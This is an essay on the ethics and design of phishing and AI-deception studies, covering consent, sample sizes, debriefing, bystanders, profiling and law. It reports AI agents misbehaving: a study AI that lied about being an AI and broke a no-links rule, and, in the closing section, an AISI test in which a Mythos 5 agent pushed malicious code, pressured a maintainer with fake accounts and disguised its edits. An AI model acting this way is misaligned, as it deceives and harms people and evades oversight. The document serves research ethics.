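A role play differs from a live test even if nobody mentions phishing in either. In *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks*, Hu and Wang (2018) ran both with people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. In the role play, participants looked at screenshots of emails and said what they would do. The most effective fake email was a notice about a delayed message, and 44% of those who saw it without a security warning said they would click the link.

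For the live test, Hu and Wang recruited other people for what seemed to be a short survey, paid them, waited ten days and sent the same kind of notice in Mechanical Turk's name. Of the 94 people who opened it without a security warning, 46 clicked (49%), which was surprisingly close to the role play's result. But this group included 176 people whose email settings allowed tracking, so only 26% of those who could be tracked clicked. The role play was a decent guide to what people do with a fake once they have opened it, but a poor one to how many recipients will click.

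Hu and Wang also tested a security warning displayed in the email. In the role play, it significantly reduced clicks on all four fakes. In the live test, the click rate fell from 49% to 37%, which was not statistically significant, and they concluded that the warning had less effect when people were caught off guard. They may be right, but the live groups were so small that the results fit anything from a drop of about 26 percentage points to a slight rise, so the warning could have worked just as well in both settings.

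There are good reasons to expect people to respond somewhat differently to screenshots and live tests. *The Influence of Context on Response to Spear-Phishing Attacks* (Distler, 2023), a live deception study, found that people behaved less securely when they felt short of time or when an email's request fitted what they were expecting. A screenshot can't easily reproduce either condition. This supports using live tests, which researchers can run on people who know that one is coming.

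### Why existing click rates cannot settle the question

Comparing existing studies may not be a reliable way to tell whether informing people spoils the measurement, although people who knew more do seem to have clicked less. University volunteers who expected marketing clicked on AI-written emails 54% of the time. Older volunteers who had joined "a behavioral study on emails" clicked 11% of the time, and German university staff who had been told to expect phishing clicked on about 10% of personalised emails.

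The pattern means very little, because the three groups also differed in age, in how they joined and in how closely the emails fitted them. The emails reached people in different ways too. Heiding and colleagues reworded the spam they used for their control group until every email program they tried accepted it. They also sent their messages in batches of ten to avoid spam filters, and between 10:30 am and 2 pm to get more clicks. Any of these differences could change a click rate as much as a consent form does.

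Even within one study, the choice of email can affect the click rate. Heiding and Lermen report that messages by Meta's AI models got 8 clicks from 91 emails, while those by DeepSeek and GPT models got none from 73. They also sent many volunteers several emails, so their 12 clicks give a rate of 11% per volunteer but only 4.5% per email. Using the second figure would make a comparison with the German staff look quite different.

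In the university study, a formatting error changed how the link appeared in 11 of the 24 emails written by human experts. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the other 13. This 34-point gap is large but may be due to chance. All 24 people had signed up under the same description, so differences in what they were told do not explain it.

### How many people a test needs

Chance is a bigger problem than the headline percentages suggest. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true rates that would fit a result reasonably well. The Wilson interval is a version that works for small groups. If a share p of n people click, its two ends are:

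[p + 1.92/n ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + 0.96/n²)] ÷ (1 + 3.84/n)

Of the 108 older volunteers, 12 clicked, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 6.5% to 18.4% for the click rate. Of the 24 university volunteers sent the human experts' email, 13 clicked, which gives an interval of about 35% to 72%. The interval for emails written by AI alone is almost the same. Heiding and colleagues write that AI performed "on par" with human experts, but their data would also fit AI being 25 percentage points better or worse.

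Now suppose that researchers want to know whether a fuller consent form lowers the click rate from 20% to 11%. They want an 80% chance of detecting this difference if it exists, and a 5% risk of a false alarm if it doesn't. The number of people needed in each group is roughly:

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here, that is 7.85 × (0.098 + 0.160) ÷ 0.0081, or about 250 people per group. A study with 108 people split into two groups would miss this difference about three times out of four, and detecting a smaller difference would take far more than 250 people per group.

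| Click rate without the fuller form | Click rate with it | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | about 250 |
| 20% | 15% | about 900 |
| 20% | 18% | about 6,000 |

Deceptive messages burden the people who receive them whether or not the researchers learn anything, and a study too small to answer its question imposes that burden for very little in return. Small studies can still be justified. Twelve clicks from 108 people are enough to show that AI-written emails can fool some older people. Heiding and colleagues calculated beforehand that 100 to 125 participants would be enough to detect a large effect, and they found one when the AI emails did far better than ordinary spam. But they sent the experts' email to only 24 people, too few to settle how AI compares with experts.

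An ethics board could ask researchers for a calculation like this one for each question they say the deception will answer. Researchers who can't recruit enough people could drop the question or join with other universities that will use the same emails and consent form. A bigger study also means deceiving more people, so the answer has to be worth having.

### Who joins, and what that does to the comparison

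Consent forms affect who takes part as well as how participants behave. Hu and Wang told people they would have to give their email address, and note that this may have attracted people comfortable sharing it with researchers. Such people may be more trusting than average, so a study of volunteers could exaggerate the danger.

This makes it hard to interpret even a large experiment on consent forms. Imagine that researchers show a vague form to 1,000 people and a full one to another 1,000. With the vague form, 600 people join and 120 of them click (20%). With the full form, 300 join and 33 click (11%). It looks as though the full form made people more wary.

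But suppose the vague form attracted the same sort of 300 people, who clicked 11% of the time, plus another 300 who would have refused the full form and who clicked 29% of the time, which also comes to 120 clicks. In this case, the full form let the people who were easiest to fool say no, but made nobody more careful. Researchers would lose the data from those people, but it would be odd to treat their refusal as a reason not to ask them.

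### When a cautious estimate is enough

If Heiding and Lermen are right that knowing about the study made their volunteers more careful, 11% is an underestimate of the true danger. An underestimate can still be good enough for a safety decision.

Suppose an AI developer will add safeguards to a model if its phishing emails would fool more than 5% of people. The developer tests the emails on 108 volunteers who know that simulated phishing is coming, and 12 of them (11%) click. The lower bound of the 95% confidence interval is 6.5%, which is still over the limit. Unwarned people would presumably click more often, so the developer can decide to add the safeguards without deceiving anyone who hasn't agreed to it.

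This works only if the warning doesn't encourage people to click. Someone who knows that the study's links are harmless may open one out of curiosity, so the researchers should ask people why they clicked and exclude those who say they had recognised the test. The volunteers must also be no easier to fool than the people the decision is about. Members of a seniors' computer club might meet this condition for older people in general, but someone would need to check.

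A low result is much less useful. If two of the 108 volunteers clicked, the confidence interval would run from about 0.5% to 6.5%, which doesn't rule out a rate above the limit even for people who had been warned. Testing thousands of volunteers would narrow the interval, but unwarned people could still be twice as easy to fool. Openly described tests can therefore show more easily that a model is dangerous than that it is safe.

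Researchers have a better argument for concealing a test when they need to estimate what share of the public would fall for a scam than when they need to know whether a model has crossed a threshold.

### An experiment that would answer the question

Researchers can measure the effect of disclosure by randomly assigning people to different consent forms and later sending them all the same simulated phishing emails, from the same senders and at the same times. One group could read that the study is about email habits, another that it involves some deception, and a third that it includes simulated phishing. None of the studies described so far did this.

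Detecting a difference between 20% and 11% would take about 250 participants per form, or 750 in all. To see whether caution wears off, the researchers could send the first attack to half of each group after a week and to the other half after two months. Comparing the forms separately at each point would take about twice as many people. The researchers should also send everyone ordinary newsletters, to find out whether the people who read the fullest form are spotting the fakes or just ignoring their email.

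After people have signed up with the vague form, the researchers could address the problem of who joins by telling a random half about the phishing and letting them leave if they want to. If few leave, the two halves will contain much the same sort of people, and a difference in clicks will mostly reflect the warning. If many leave, the researchers will know that people who did not want to be in a phishing study were signing up with the vague form.

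Some participants in the experiment must get the vague form, so its researchers would need the same permission as the researchers whose methods they were checking. They would have a stronger case for it, because they can't measure the effect of concealment without concealing something. They could start with a milder version that compares only the general warning about deception with the specific one about phishing. If the click rates were close, researchers who already use the general warning could switch to the specific one with little effect on their results.

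A full version might find that disclosure lowers click rates by a similar proportion for many kinds of email. Evaluators could then run open tests and adjust the results, so one round of concealment would make many later rounds unnecessary. It might instead find that clicks drop sharply and are still low after two months, which would give researchers who need real-world rates the evidence they now lack that concealment is necessary.

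## What harm the tests do and whether debriefing repairs it

Even if researchers proved that they had to conceal a phishing test, an ethics board would need to know what the test does to the people it fools. They can feel frightened or ashamed, or trust other people less afterwards, even when, as researchers usually point out, the links are harmless and nobody loses money or a password.

Two studies provide most of the evidence. Tolsdorf, Langer and Lo Iacono (2025), in *Phishing Susceptibility and the (In-)Effectiveness of Common Anti-Phishing Interventions*, surveyed staff at a German university hospital who had just fallen for a simulated phishing email. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, had an AI system befriend volunteers for a week, as a romance scammer would.

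| Possible harm | Have these researchers measured it? |
|---|---|
| Alarm or shame at having been fooled | Yes, in the hospital, just after people learned the truth |
| Attachment to a false person | Partly. Gressel and colleagues measured trust and connection before people learned the truth, but not distress afterwards |
| Lost trust in researchers, employers or other people | No |
| Exposed personal data | No, though the hospital study had one leak |
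| Later caution towards genuine messages | No |

Caution towards genuine messages could be the most serious of these harms. If the retired teacher ignores a real message from her doctor because she takes it for another test, the result could be much worse than a few minutes' embarrassment. One of Distler's participants was already afraid of mistaking a genuine email for phishing. Researchers could check for this harm by sending volunteers a genuine message that needs a reply before the test and another after it, then comparing how many reply each time.

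### Fear and shame at a German hospital

In January 2024, the hospital sent 7,044 accounts simulated phishing emails that linked to a copy of its login page. About a quarter of the staff typed something in and pressed "Login", which took them straight to a debriefing page. There they read that this was a simulation, that nobody had stored their login details and that they would face no professional consequences. The researchers also invited them to fill in a short survey, and 530 (29%) did.

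Of these, 60% said they felt at least moderately scared, 41% ashamed, 36% guilty and 25% hostile. People with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer, but even if nobody else felt scared, the 60% amounts to about 320 people, or 17% of everyone who fell for an email.

Tolsdorf and colleagues asked only about negative feelings, and only once, so their results don't show how many people were also grateful or how many still felt bad the next day. The results do suggest that reassurance can't prevent the first shock, since people answered on a page where they had just read that no harm was done.

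Volunteers at home might react less strongly than hospital staff, who work under heavy strain. This hospital had to reschedule the simulation because of a strike. Still, researchers who test volunteers could put the same four questions on their own debriefing pages, and people could answer them in less than a minute.

A few reactions reached the researchers directly. One employee reported the fake site to its hosting company. The company forwarded the report, with the employee's name, to the researchers, who were not supposed to learn anyone's identity. Another employee wrote to the researchers with ethical objections. A third reported technical trouble with the login page, unaware that it was fake.

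### A week with an AI friend

In a romance-baiting scam, a criminal spends weeks befriending or courting someone by text message, then talks them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people from inside such operations. Most were trafficking survivors whom the gangs had forced to write the messages. The researchers then simulated the trust-building stage to see whether an AI system could do the same work.

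Thirty-two volunteers from a university community and its networks enrolled in a study of online communication and relationships. Ten withdrew, leaving 22 for the analysis. For seven days, each volunteer chatted on WhatsApp with two partners, believing both were people. One was a person with six hours of training. The other was an AI agent with an invented identity, such as a 31-year-old freelance software engineer in Mumbai. It made typing mistakes, waited before replying and had instructions to deny being an AI.

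Both partners followed a daily plan based on scammers' playbooks. On the fourth day, the AI pretended to be ill to win sympathy. On the seventh, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers (about 10 people), and the human persuaded 18% (about 4). Volunteers also trusted the AI more and felt more connected to it. However, the two partners recommended different apps and gave different reasons, which may explain some of the gap.

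The researchers took more precautions than most phishing researchers do:

- They screened volunteers for distress before enrolling them.
- They kept the chats platonic and limited them to text.
- They used software that raised an alert at signs of anxiety, harassment or self-harm.
- A research assistant reviewed the chats twice a day.
- They had stop rules. A moderate alert would pause both chats and lead to a phone call the same day, and a severe one would end them and lead to a referral for counselling.
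- They debriefed volunteers from a script and offered to delete their data.

They also banned links, but the AI broke this rule on the last day by sending a shortened link to the app.

Gressel and colleagues report no adverse events and say that people withdrew for lack of time or interest. This is only partly reassuring, because if 9% of people reacted badly to such a study, a group of 32 would still have about a one in twenty chance of including none of them.

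One volunteer suspected that the partner was an AI and asked about it. The AI replied that it was typing between work projects, and the volunteer believed it. After learning the truth, the volunteer wrote, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real."

The remark could express amazement, loss or both, and the volunteer who made it had really enjoyed the chats. The researchers asked volunteers afterwards whether they were surprised, but not whether they were upset. Their alerts and daily reviews covered the week of chatting, when volunteers still believed they had made a friend. Any hurt from losing that friend would come later, when they read the debriefing, so the absence of adverse events is weak evidence against it. The study's main measure of success also tracked this risk, because a volunteer who trusted the AI more could be hurt more by learning the truth.

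The AI's denial is harder to defend than the original deception. The Belmont commission required truthful answers to direct questions about research. Both partners had introduced themselves as part of the study team, so a volunteer who asked the AI what it was was asking the researchers, who had arranged for the AI to lie.

The debriefing also had gaps. Volunteers first learned that one of their partners was an AI, then had to guess which one before the researchers told them. In the published wording, the researchers describe the human partner only as a member of their team. They leave out that this person had also trained in scammers' tactics, so a volunteer could leave believing that at least the human's friendship was sincere. The researchers also do not report whether they told the truth to the 10 people who withdrew.

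### Is it like everyday messaging?

An ethics board approved the study as minimal risk, partly because the risks were "no greater than everyday online messaging", where people can't be sure who they are talking to. People do meet strangers online, grow fond of them and never hear from them again. A week of platonic chat is milder than that, and nobody wanted the volunteers' money.

But in everyday messaging people choose whether to reply, whereas the researchers asked these volunteers to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner and paid only those who finished the week. The volunteers also had less reason to be suspicious than someone who hears from a stranger at home, because a university had introduced them to their partners. The partners also followed a seven-day plan for winning the volunteers' trust, which few strangers would do.

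The comparison also covers only the common experience of not knowing who is on the other end, and leaves out the likelier harm of becoming attached to someone who did not exist. Gressel and colleagues recognised this danger and limited the study to a week partly to reduce it.

William & Mary has a better test: deception must not add risks beyond those participants would have accepted if fully informed. A board applying it would ask whether someone would agree to spend a week growing fond of a false friend, regardless of how common false friends are online. Many people might agree out of curiosity. Gressel and colleagues asked volunteers whether knowing about the AI would have changed their responses, and could have asked whether knowing would have stopped them from joining.

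The volunteers also took a privacy risk that they could not have known about while they believed they were texting a person, such as a software engineer in Mumbai. They had agreed to let the researchers record and analyse their chats, but the AI agent ran on commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so anything they confided to it also went through an outside company's system.

### Can debriefing do harm?

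In their 2007 defence of waiving consent, which CAIDA quotes, Finn and Jakobsson also argued that debriefing might do more harm than the test itself. On this view, debriefing upsets people who would otherwise never have known about the study.

The hospital results give some support to the argument against debriefing, since people reported fear and shame on the page where they learned the truth. CAIDA replies that the argument is self-defeating, because the fact that people would be upset to learn researchers had deceived them is a strange reason to deceive them completely.

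This reply is mostly right, but people can be upset for different reasons. The teacher might be annoyed with herself for clicking but not mind the study, or she might object to the study itself. Researchers can find out which only by telling her about the study and asking. If they don't tell participants, they won't hear from those who would have refused, and their next ethics application will accurately report that no one complained.

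People are also unlikely to be better off not knowing. Someone who types her password into a fake page may realise her mistake an hour later, and she will think a criminal has her password unless the researchers tell her it was a test. She may also learn about the study from a colleague or a newspaper, which would probably be worse than hearing it from the researchers. Failing to debrief volunteers would be even harder to justify in the romance study, where a volunteer might keep writing to the AI or wonder what she had done to make it stop replying. Finn himself included debriefing among the safeguards he recommended in 2018.

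Researchers can make the debriefing less painful. Distler spoke to each of her 14 participants in person, minutes after the phishing email arrived, and explained that even experts find phishing hard to recognise. None of the four who had clicked had told anyone, but they had had only about five minutes to do so. In a conversation, a researcher can notice that someone is upset and respond. Speaking to thousands of participants in person is impractical, but a large study can still offer a phone call to anyone who wants one.

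### Telling people at once or later

People who click can learn the truth immediately, as in the hospital, or when the whole study ends. Telling them immediately leaves them less time to worry about a stolen password, and some employers also favour it for teaching. Bender, Horn and colleagues tested feedback straight after a mistake, which they call a "teachable moment", with about 11,000 employees of a large American company.

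Debriefing people as soon as they fall for the message has drawbacks. A nurse who has just read the debriefing page may warn the rest of the ward. She may also read it alone in the middle of a shift, with no time to ask questions. People who don't fall for the message don't see the page, so they need a later explanation anyway.

Delaying the debriefing stops participants from warning others and lets researchers tell everyone together, but people hold false beliefs for longer. How long researchers need to wait depends on how quickly people respond. In the hospital, 6.5% of staff tried to log in during the first 12 hours. Attempts peaked again on the next working day, and after four and a half days fewer than 0.7% of staff tried in each 12-hour period. Researchers who send all their emails at once could therefore tell everyone within about a week and lose very little data, though those who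 send several messages over months have a better reason to wait.

Debriefing in two stages would suit most email tests. Anyone who clicks would see a short page explaining that the message was part of a study, that nothing was taken and who to call, and asking them not to warn others yet. When the study ends, everyone would get the full explanation, including people who never clicked and people who withdrew. If some volunteers warn their friends anyway, the click rate will be slightly too low, but that is better than leaving people to worry.

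In the romance study, the researchers could not give volunteers immediate notice because they were measuring a friendship that took a week to form. In this kind of test, the delay causes part of the harm because it gives volunteers time to become attached. A longer simulation would be more realistic, since real scams often last for months, but it would give them even more time.

### Letting people take back their data

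According to Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception*, consent in deceptive research usually omits all or part of the true purpose and the risk of the deception itself. Someone who signs such a form has agreed to let researchers use her data for a different study from the one they are running. Once she learns the truth, she can at least decide whether they may keep the data they got by deceiving her, which is often her first informed choice about the study.

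The choice to have data deleted matters more when the data reveal more. A record that somebody clicked on a parcel notice reveals little about her, but a week of messages to a trusted friend may cover her family, her health and her loneliness. She might never have written them had she known the friend was a machine. Gressel and colleagues say that they offered deletion, but their published debriefing text doesn't mention it. In that text, they assure people that their data remain confidential and give a contact for questions. If the offer came only in another message, some volunteers may have missed it.

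Distler asked people for their consent again after explaining the deception, and all 14 agreed. Asking again is better than offering deletion on request, because researchers who only offer deletion treat silence as agreement. But it is awkward to refuse a researcher who is standing in your office, so a form that people can return later would make it easier to say no.

As in Braunschweig, anonymity meant that nobody in the hospital could withdraw. Researchers may be able to protect privacy and still allow withdrawal if the debriefing page shows each person a random code that matches her record but isn't connected to her name. She could then have her record removed by sending back the code, without saying who she was. Researchers would have to handle the codes carefully, and people who never reached the page would need another way to get a code.

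Payment can also put pressure on people. In the romance study, volunteers learned about the AI partway through the final survey, which they had to submit to be paid. Anyone who was upset still had to answer questions about what they had liked most and least about chatting with the AI. Researchers should pay people before the debriefing, or promise at the start of it that they will be paid whatever they decide.

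### Do people learn from being fooled?

Researchers often count learning as a benefit of these tests, and a real benefit could outweigh a little embarrassment. The best evidence against assuming that people learn from them is a 2025 trial by Ho, Mirian and colleagues. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* followed 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health through eight months of simulated phishing. The trial randomly assigned them to five groups. In four groups, anyone who clicked saw a page of anti-phishing training. In the fifth, anyone who clicked saw an error message, with no debriefing.

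The click rate averaged only 1.7 percentage points lower in the trained groups than in the untrained group. The choice of email mattered far more, with average click rates ranging from 1.8% for a message about an Outlook password to 30.8% for one about holiday policy. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once.

One reason is that people barely looked at the training. More than half of the sessions ended within 10 seconds, and people completed only 24% of them. Those who completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking later, but they may have been more careful to begin with. People who completed several static lessons had a higher risk of clicking.

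Ho and colleagues tested what a training page adds for people who already receive simulated phishing. All five groups received the simulated phishing, so the trial can't show whether being tested makes people warier. Research volunteers may learn more than busy employees, because they chose to take part and may read the debriefing with interest. Ho and colleagues make a similar point about earlier laboratory studies, in which volunteers spent several minutes on the training and learned more from it.

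*Beyond the Click* (Dawkins and Haney, 2026) calls the effectiveness of this training "hotly-debated", but the trial is reason enough not to assume that volunteers benefit. Researchers could measure any benefit by openly quizzing volunteers on spotting phishing some weeks later and comparing their scores with those of people who had read the same advice without being fooled first. If both groups did equally well, the lesson wouldn't justify the deception, since researchers could just hand out the advice.

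### Older and previously defrauded volunteers

These questions are most pressing for the people criminals would target. Gressel and colleagues' interviews show that scammers look for money, loneliness and eagerness for connection, and drop people who keep expressing doubts. A study of university volunteers may understate the danger, as the researchers acknowledge, because their participants probably knew more about technology than most real targets.

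Researchers have a good reason to include people at greater risk. If they test only people who are hard to fool, a company may conclude that its model is safer than it is, and that mistake is most likely to hurt the people who were left out. Excluding everyone over 70 would also be insulting. Many older people can judge for themselves whether to join a study, and someone who has lost money to a scam may be keen to help others avoid one.

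But the qualities that make these people informative also make the test riskier for them. For someone who has lost her savings to a scam, a simulated one could bring back the fear and shame. An older woman who clicks may worry that her children will take over her bank account if they find out. Lonely people stand to lose the most when a friend turns out to be a program, and distress screening may miss them because they can be lonely without being in distress. A record of who clicked would also be valuable to a criminal, so researchers need to guard it closely or avoid linking it to names.

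Gressel and colleagues handled this partly by using different methods with different people. They interviewed five scam victims from a peer-support group and many trafficking survivors, and deceived none of them. They spoke only to people who were physically safe and mentally stable enough to take part, and took notes instead of recording. From the interviews they learned how scammers choose and hold on to their targets, which they could not have learned from click rates.

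Live tests should start with people at lower risk, and researchers should measure distress as carefully as they measure clicks. If few people are upset and those who are recover quickly, the researchers can move on to small groups of older volunteers, after agreeing how much distress would stop the study. They could also ask members of a seniors' club to read the messages first and reject any that seem cruel.

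At sign-up, researchers could ask privately about recent fraud, bereavement and illness. Asking about all three reveals less about the study than asking only about fraud. Anyone who reports a recent loss could get a full description of the phishing before deciding whether to take part, or could judge messages they know are tests instead of receiving a live attack. The study would be less realistic for these volunteers, but researchers would still get their responses.

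After a live test, a researcher should phone each older or previously defrauded volunteer who was fooled, and phone again a few weeks later. On the second call, the researcher could ask whether the volunteer still feels bad about being fooled, and whether she has stopped answering messages from people she knows.

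## People and organisations that never agreed to take part

The retired teacher can agree to receive fake emails only on her own behalf. The message about her rehearsal might carry the choir director's name, her husband might open it on their shared tablet, and an email company has to deliver it. A single phishing email can affect several people who are not targets but whom researchers should still respect, according to the Menlo Report.

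### Bystanders

Researchers usually hide a test because people who know about it may behave differently. This reason rarely applies to bystanders, because nobody is measuring what they do. The choir director could read the email, agree to the use of her name and keep quiet, and the teacher would be no more suspicious than before. So a researcher who uses someone's name without asking can't usually argue that asking would have spoiled the study. The Indiana study, which used students' names to write to their friends, is a harder case, because the students might have warned them. Inventing the senders would have avoided the problem, but then the study couldn't have measured how much people trust a friend's name.

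Even an invented sender can involve a real organisation. In the university study by Heiding and colleagues, the email written by human experts claimed to come from a fictional esteemed researcher at a real, well-known university. The university's staff may have to answer people who write to ask whether such an email is genuine. Researchers should give a university or bank the chance to refuse before they use its name.

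An invented person can also match a real one. Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues (2025), in *Victim as a Service*, describe Chatterbox, a system in which an AI poses as a victim to keep online scammers talking. They required that none of its 37 characters correspond to a real individual, so they combined common first and last names and placed the characters in large American cities. Avoiding a match is harder in a phishing test, where the sender often claims a particular job at a particular place. Someone who works there may have the same common name, so researchers need to check the staff list first.

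Household members can become participants by accident. Heiding and colleagues gave each volunteer a unique link, which is a common way to record who clicked. If a volunteer's husband opens her link, she is recorded as having fallen for the message. He may also feel foolish, and he never agreed to take part. If he replies to the message and the researchers analyse his reply, he arguably meets the Common Rule's definition of a human subject. Phone tests are riskier in this respect because anyone at home can pick up. A caller should ask for the volunteer by name and end the call if someone else answers, and a debriefing page can ask whether the reader is the person who signed up.

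A volunteer may also pass the message on. If the teacher forwards the rehearsal email to the choir, thirty people could turn up on the wrong evening, and the researchers will debrief only her. Before sending anything, researchers should ask what would happen if everyone who saw the message believed it. By that standard, an invitation to a fictional concert survey is safer than false news about a real rehearsal.

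A test sent to a work address also affects the employer. The employer's security staff may spend an afternoon investigating, and a manager may blame the volunteer for clicking. Researchers can use personal addresses or ask the employer's permission as well as the volunteer's. Email providers have a weaker claim to be asked, because a few hundred harmless messages barely add to the traffic they handle. Researchers should still tell them whom to contact about complaints, like the one that reached the company hosting the German hospital's fake login page.

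### Profiles built from public information

Some of the people a test affects never see a message. For the university study, Heiding and colleagues built an AI agent that searched Google, read web pages and wrote a profile of each target, usually stopping after two to five sources. The agent started from the affiliation and field of work that volunteers had entered at sign-up, so it could easily find the right person even if the name was common.

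Heiding and colleagues used AI models to gather information about participants, and they call the results "personalized vulnerability profiles". The information was accurate and useful in 88% of cases, and the profile was inaccurate for 4% of participants. The models never refused to do this research. The team published a shortened example about one of its own members. It covers that researcher's interests and a paper, and its section on colleagues includes a name taken from the researcher's personal website.

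The volunteers had agreed to let the researchers use their background information to send them targeted marketing emails. Giving a volunteer's affiliation to an AI search agent is, strictly speaking, a use of that information. But most people would take the agreement to mean that a computer science student gets emails about computer science. They would not expect the agent to look up her projects and the people she works with.

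The philosopher Thomas Ploug argued in 2023 that people should have a right not to be subjected to AI profiling based on publicly available data unless they give explicit informed consent. He rejected the kind of defence that says everything in the profile was already public, so the agent did only what any curious person could do. He argued that data protection matters partly because others can use what they know about us to control or stigmatise us, and that AI profiling exposes people to this more than other ways of handling data do. One of his main examples is the use of social media posts to predict depression. A trained model can infer things that a person never published and may not know herself, while someone scrolling through her photos might form only a vague impression.

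Ploug's argument is strongest where a system infers something hidden. A list of the retired teacher's hobbies is less intrusive, and a human criminal could compile it too. The main difference between the criminal and the AI here seems to be cost, but that difference matters. The teacher used to be protected because nobody would have spent an hour researching her choir to send her one email, whereas AI models did this kind of research on thousands of staff at Braunschweig for almost nothing.

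Researchers can ask people for permission to profile them, even if a profile that no person reads, and that the researchers delete within a week, intrudes less than a nosy neighbour does. If the profiling intrudes so little, people would probably agree to it. A consent form can say that an AI system will search for public information without mentioning phishing. This might make some volunteers a little more suspicious of a message that mentions their hobbies, but it gives away much less than naming the attack.

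A volunteer's agreement doesn't cover the colleagues named in her profile. If 50 profiles named three colleagues each, the researchers would hold information about up to 150 people who had never heard of the study. The agent could leave out colleagues' names, but the test might then understate the danger, since a coworker's name can help make an email convincing. A reasonable compromise is to keep only the names that a message will use, ask those people for permission where possible, and delete the names as soon as the test ends.

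### When the agent finds the wrong person

The 4% amounts to four people if it refers to all 101 volunteers, or two if it refers only to the half who received AI-written emails. An inaccurate profile may contain mistakes about the right person or describe someone else with the same name.

If the file on a volunteer describes someone else, the study now holds information about a stranger who didn't join it, and the volunteer may receive an email containing the stranger's details. This is harmless if the detail is an interest in chess. But if the stranger has written online about her cancer treatment, the volunteer could get a message offering support for an illness she doesn't have, and might reasonably worry that her doctor had made a mistake.

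The error rate would also be harder to keep low outside universities. Students and academics often have web pages listing their department and publications, while a retired teacher may share her name with a dozen people and have no page of her own. Researchers could ask each volunteer at sign-up for the address of one web page about them, and have a person check the volunteer's profile against that page before the system writes anything.

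### What European data-protection law requires

American research rules give people in these profiles little protection. The Common Rule covers people whom researchers contact or whose identifiable private information they use, and a page that anyone can read is usually not private. The European Union's 2016 General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about an identifiable living person even if it is public, so it applies to the volunteer, her colleagues and the stranger with the same name. The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, so researchers need to check the current text.

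Under the 2016 text, researchers first need a legal basis for using the data. Consent is one such basis, but it must be specific and informed, so agreeing to "a study of email habits" would not cover profiling. A public university can often rely instead on its public task of doing research. A company may be able to claim a legitimate interest, which it must weigh against the interests of the people it profiles.

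Anyone who collects personal data about someone from another source must also normally tell that person within a month, or in the first message if the data is used to contact them. Few people would be deceived by a phishing email that began with a privacy notice, but the regulation has an exception for cases where telling people would seriously impair the purpose of the processing. A second exception, aimed especially at research, covers cases where telling people would take disproportionate effort. Researchers can make a good case for the first exception while a test is running, but not after it ends. For the target's colleagues, they would usually need the second, and would then have to protect those people in other ways, such as publishing a notice about the study.

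Stricter rules apply to data that reveal someone's health, religion, politics or sex life. An agent that searches freely can easily collect such data by accident. If the teacher sings in a church choir, her profile may reveal her religion. Researchers may use sensitive data that people have clearly made public themselves, but the choir may have posted the list of singers without asking her. Researchers should therefore have the agent discard such data before it writes the profile.

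Ploug thinks the GDPR falls short because it does not guarantee a right to refuse AI profiling based on public data. People can object to some uses of their data, but this doesn't help them if they don't know they have been profiled.

### Anti-fraud and computer-misuse law

Researchers who deceive people may also have to worry about criminal law. Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler (2025), in *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*, met this problem while planning a study of online age checks. They wanted a participant to try to fool the checks with simple disguises and various identity cards. They had taken care to avoid unauthorised access to computer systems, but learned from discussions with a legal clinic that anti-fraud laws were the bigger obstacle.

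The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American computer-misuse law, is less of a threat to researchers than it was. The Supreme Court narrowed it in 2021, and in 2022 the Justice Department announced a policy of not charging good-faith security research under it. Xiao and colleagues say many people now believe the remaining legal risks are only civil. But wire fraud, roughly the use of electronic communications to cheat someone out of money or property, is a federal crime, and state and federal laws also cover identity fraud.

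Lawyers and researchers have disagreed for years about whether phishing studies count as fraud. In a 2006 book, Jakobsson and Myers argued that they don't, because defrauding someone means taking advantage of them and researchers don't intend to benefit in that way. Two years later, Soghoian warned that some field experiments on phishing could be considered fraud. Xiao and colleagues think the legal question is more complicated than the 2006 argument suggests. Jakobsson later acknowledged, with other co-authors, that a study identical to reality "constitutes a real-world fraud attempt".

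A phishing test that takes nothing of value is unlikely to count as wire fraud, particularly if the volunteer agreed to receive simulated phishing, because it is then hard to claim that anyone cheated her. Researchers who hid the phishing at sign-up can't use that defence and have to rely on having taken nothing of value. The legal risk grows if researchers collect passwords or get people to send money, even if they intend to return the money.

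A volunteer's agreement doesn't settle claims by others. A bank may object under trademark law if a test uses its name. Xiao and colleagues list trademark law among the laws that can affect such research, along with wiretap law and the federal law on commercial email. Wiretap law could matter if a test records a phone call. Some American states require everyone on a call to agree to a recording, so the volunteer's agreement is not enough there if her husband answers the phone.

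If a volunteer types her work password into a fake page and the AI system uses it to log in, her consent is not enough, because her employer decides who may enter its systems. Researchers can avoid this problem by never using the passwords volunteers enter, and preferably never receiving them.

### An AI system that chose its own targets

In most of the phishing tests so far, researchers decided whom to contact and the AI system only wrote the messages. An AI agent that can act on the internet may contact someone the researchers never chose.

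This happened in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. It was a cybersecurity test, not a study of volunteers, and was not meant to deceive anyone. The agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI gave them internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

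According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran the test 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent took action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's model Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took its actions in nine of its 43 runs.

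In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to a real, public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and created fake accounts to pressure one of them into approving the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. The agent also sent messages and files to other people, and one member of the public opened the malicious code in an isolated environment built for handling such code.

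AISI found that no real-world harm resulted. It worked with GitHub, the site that hosted the project, to notify the users the agent had contacted. The maintainer therefore learned the truth afterwards, as a volunteer would in a debriefing, but had never agreed to take part.

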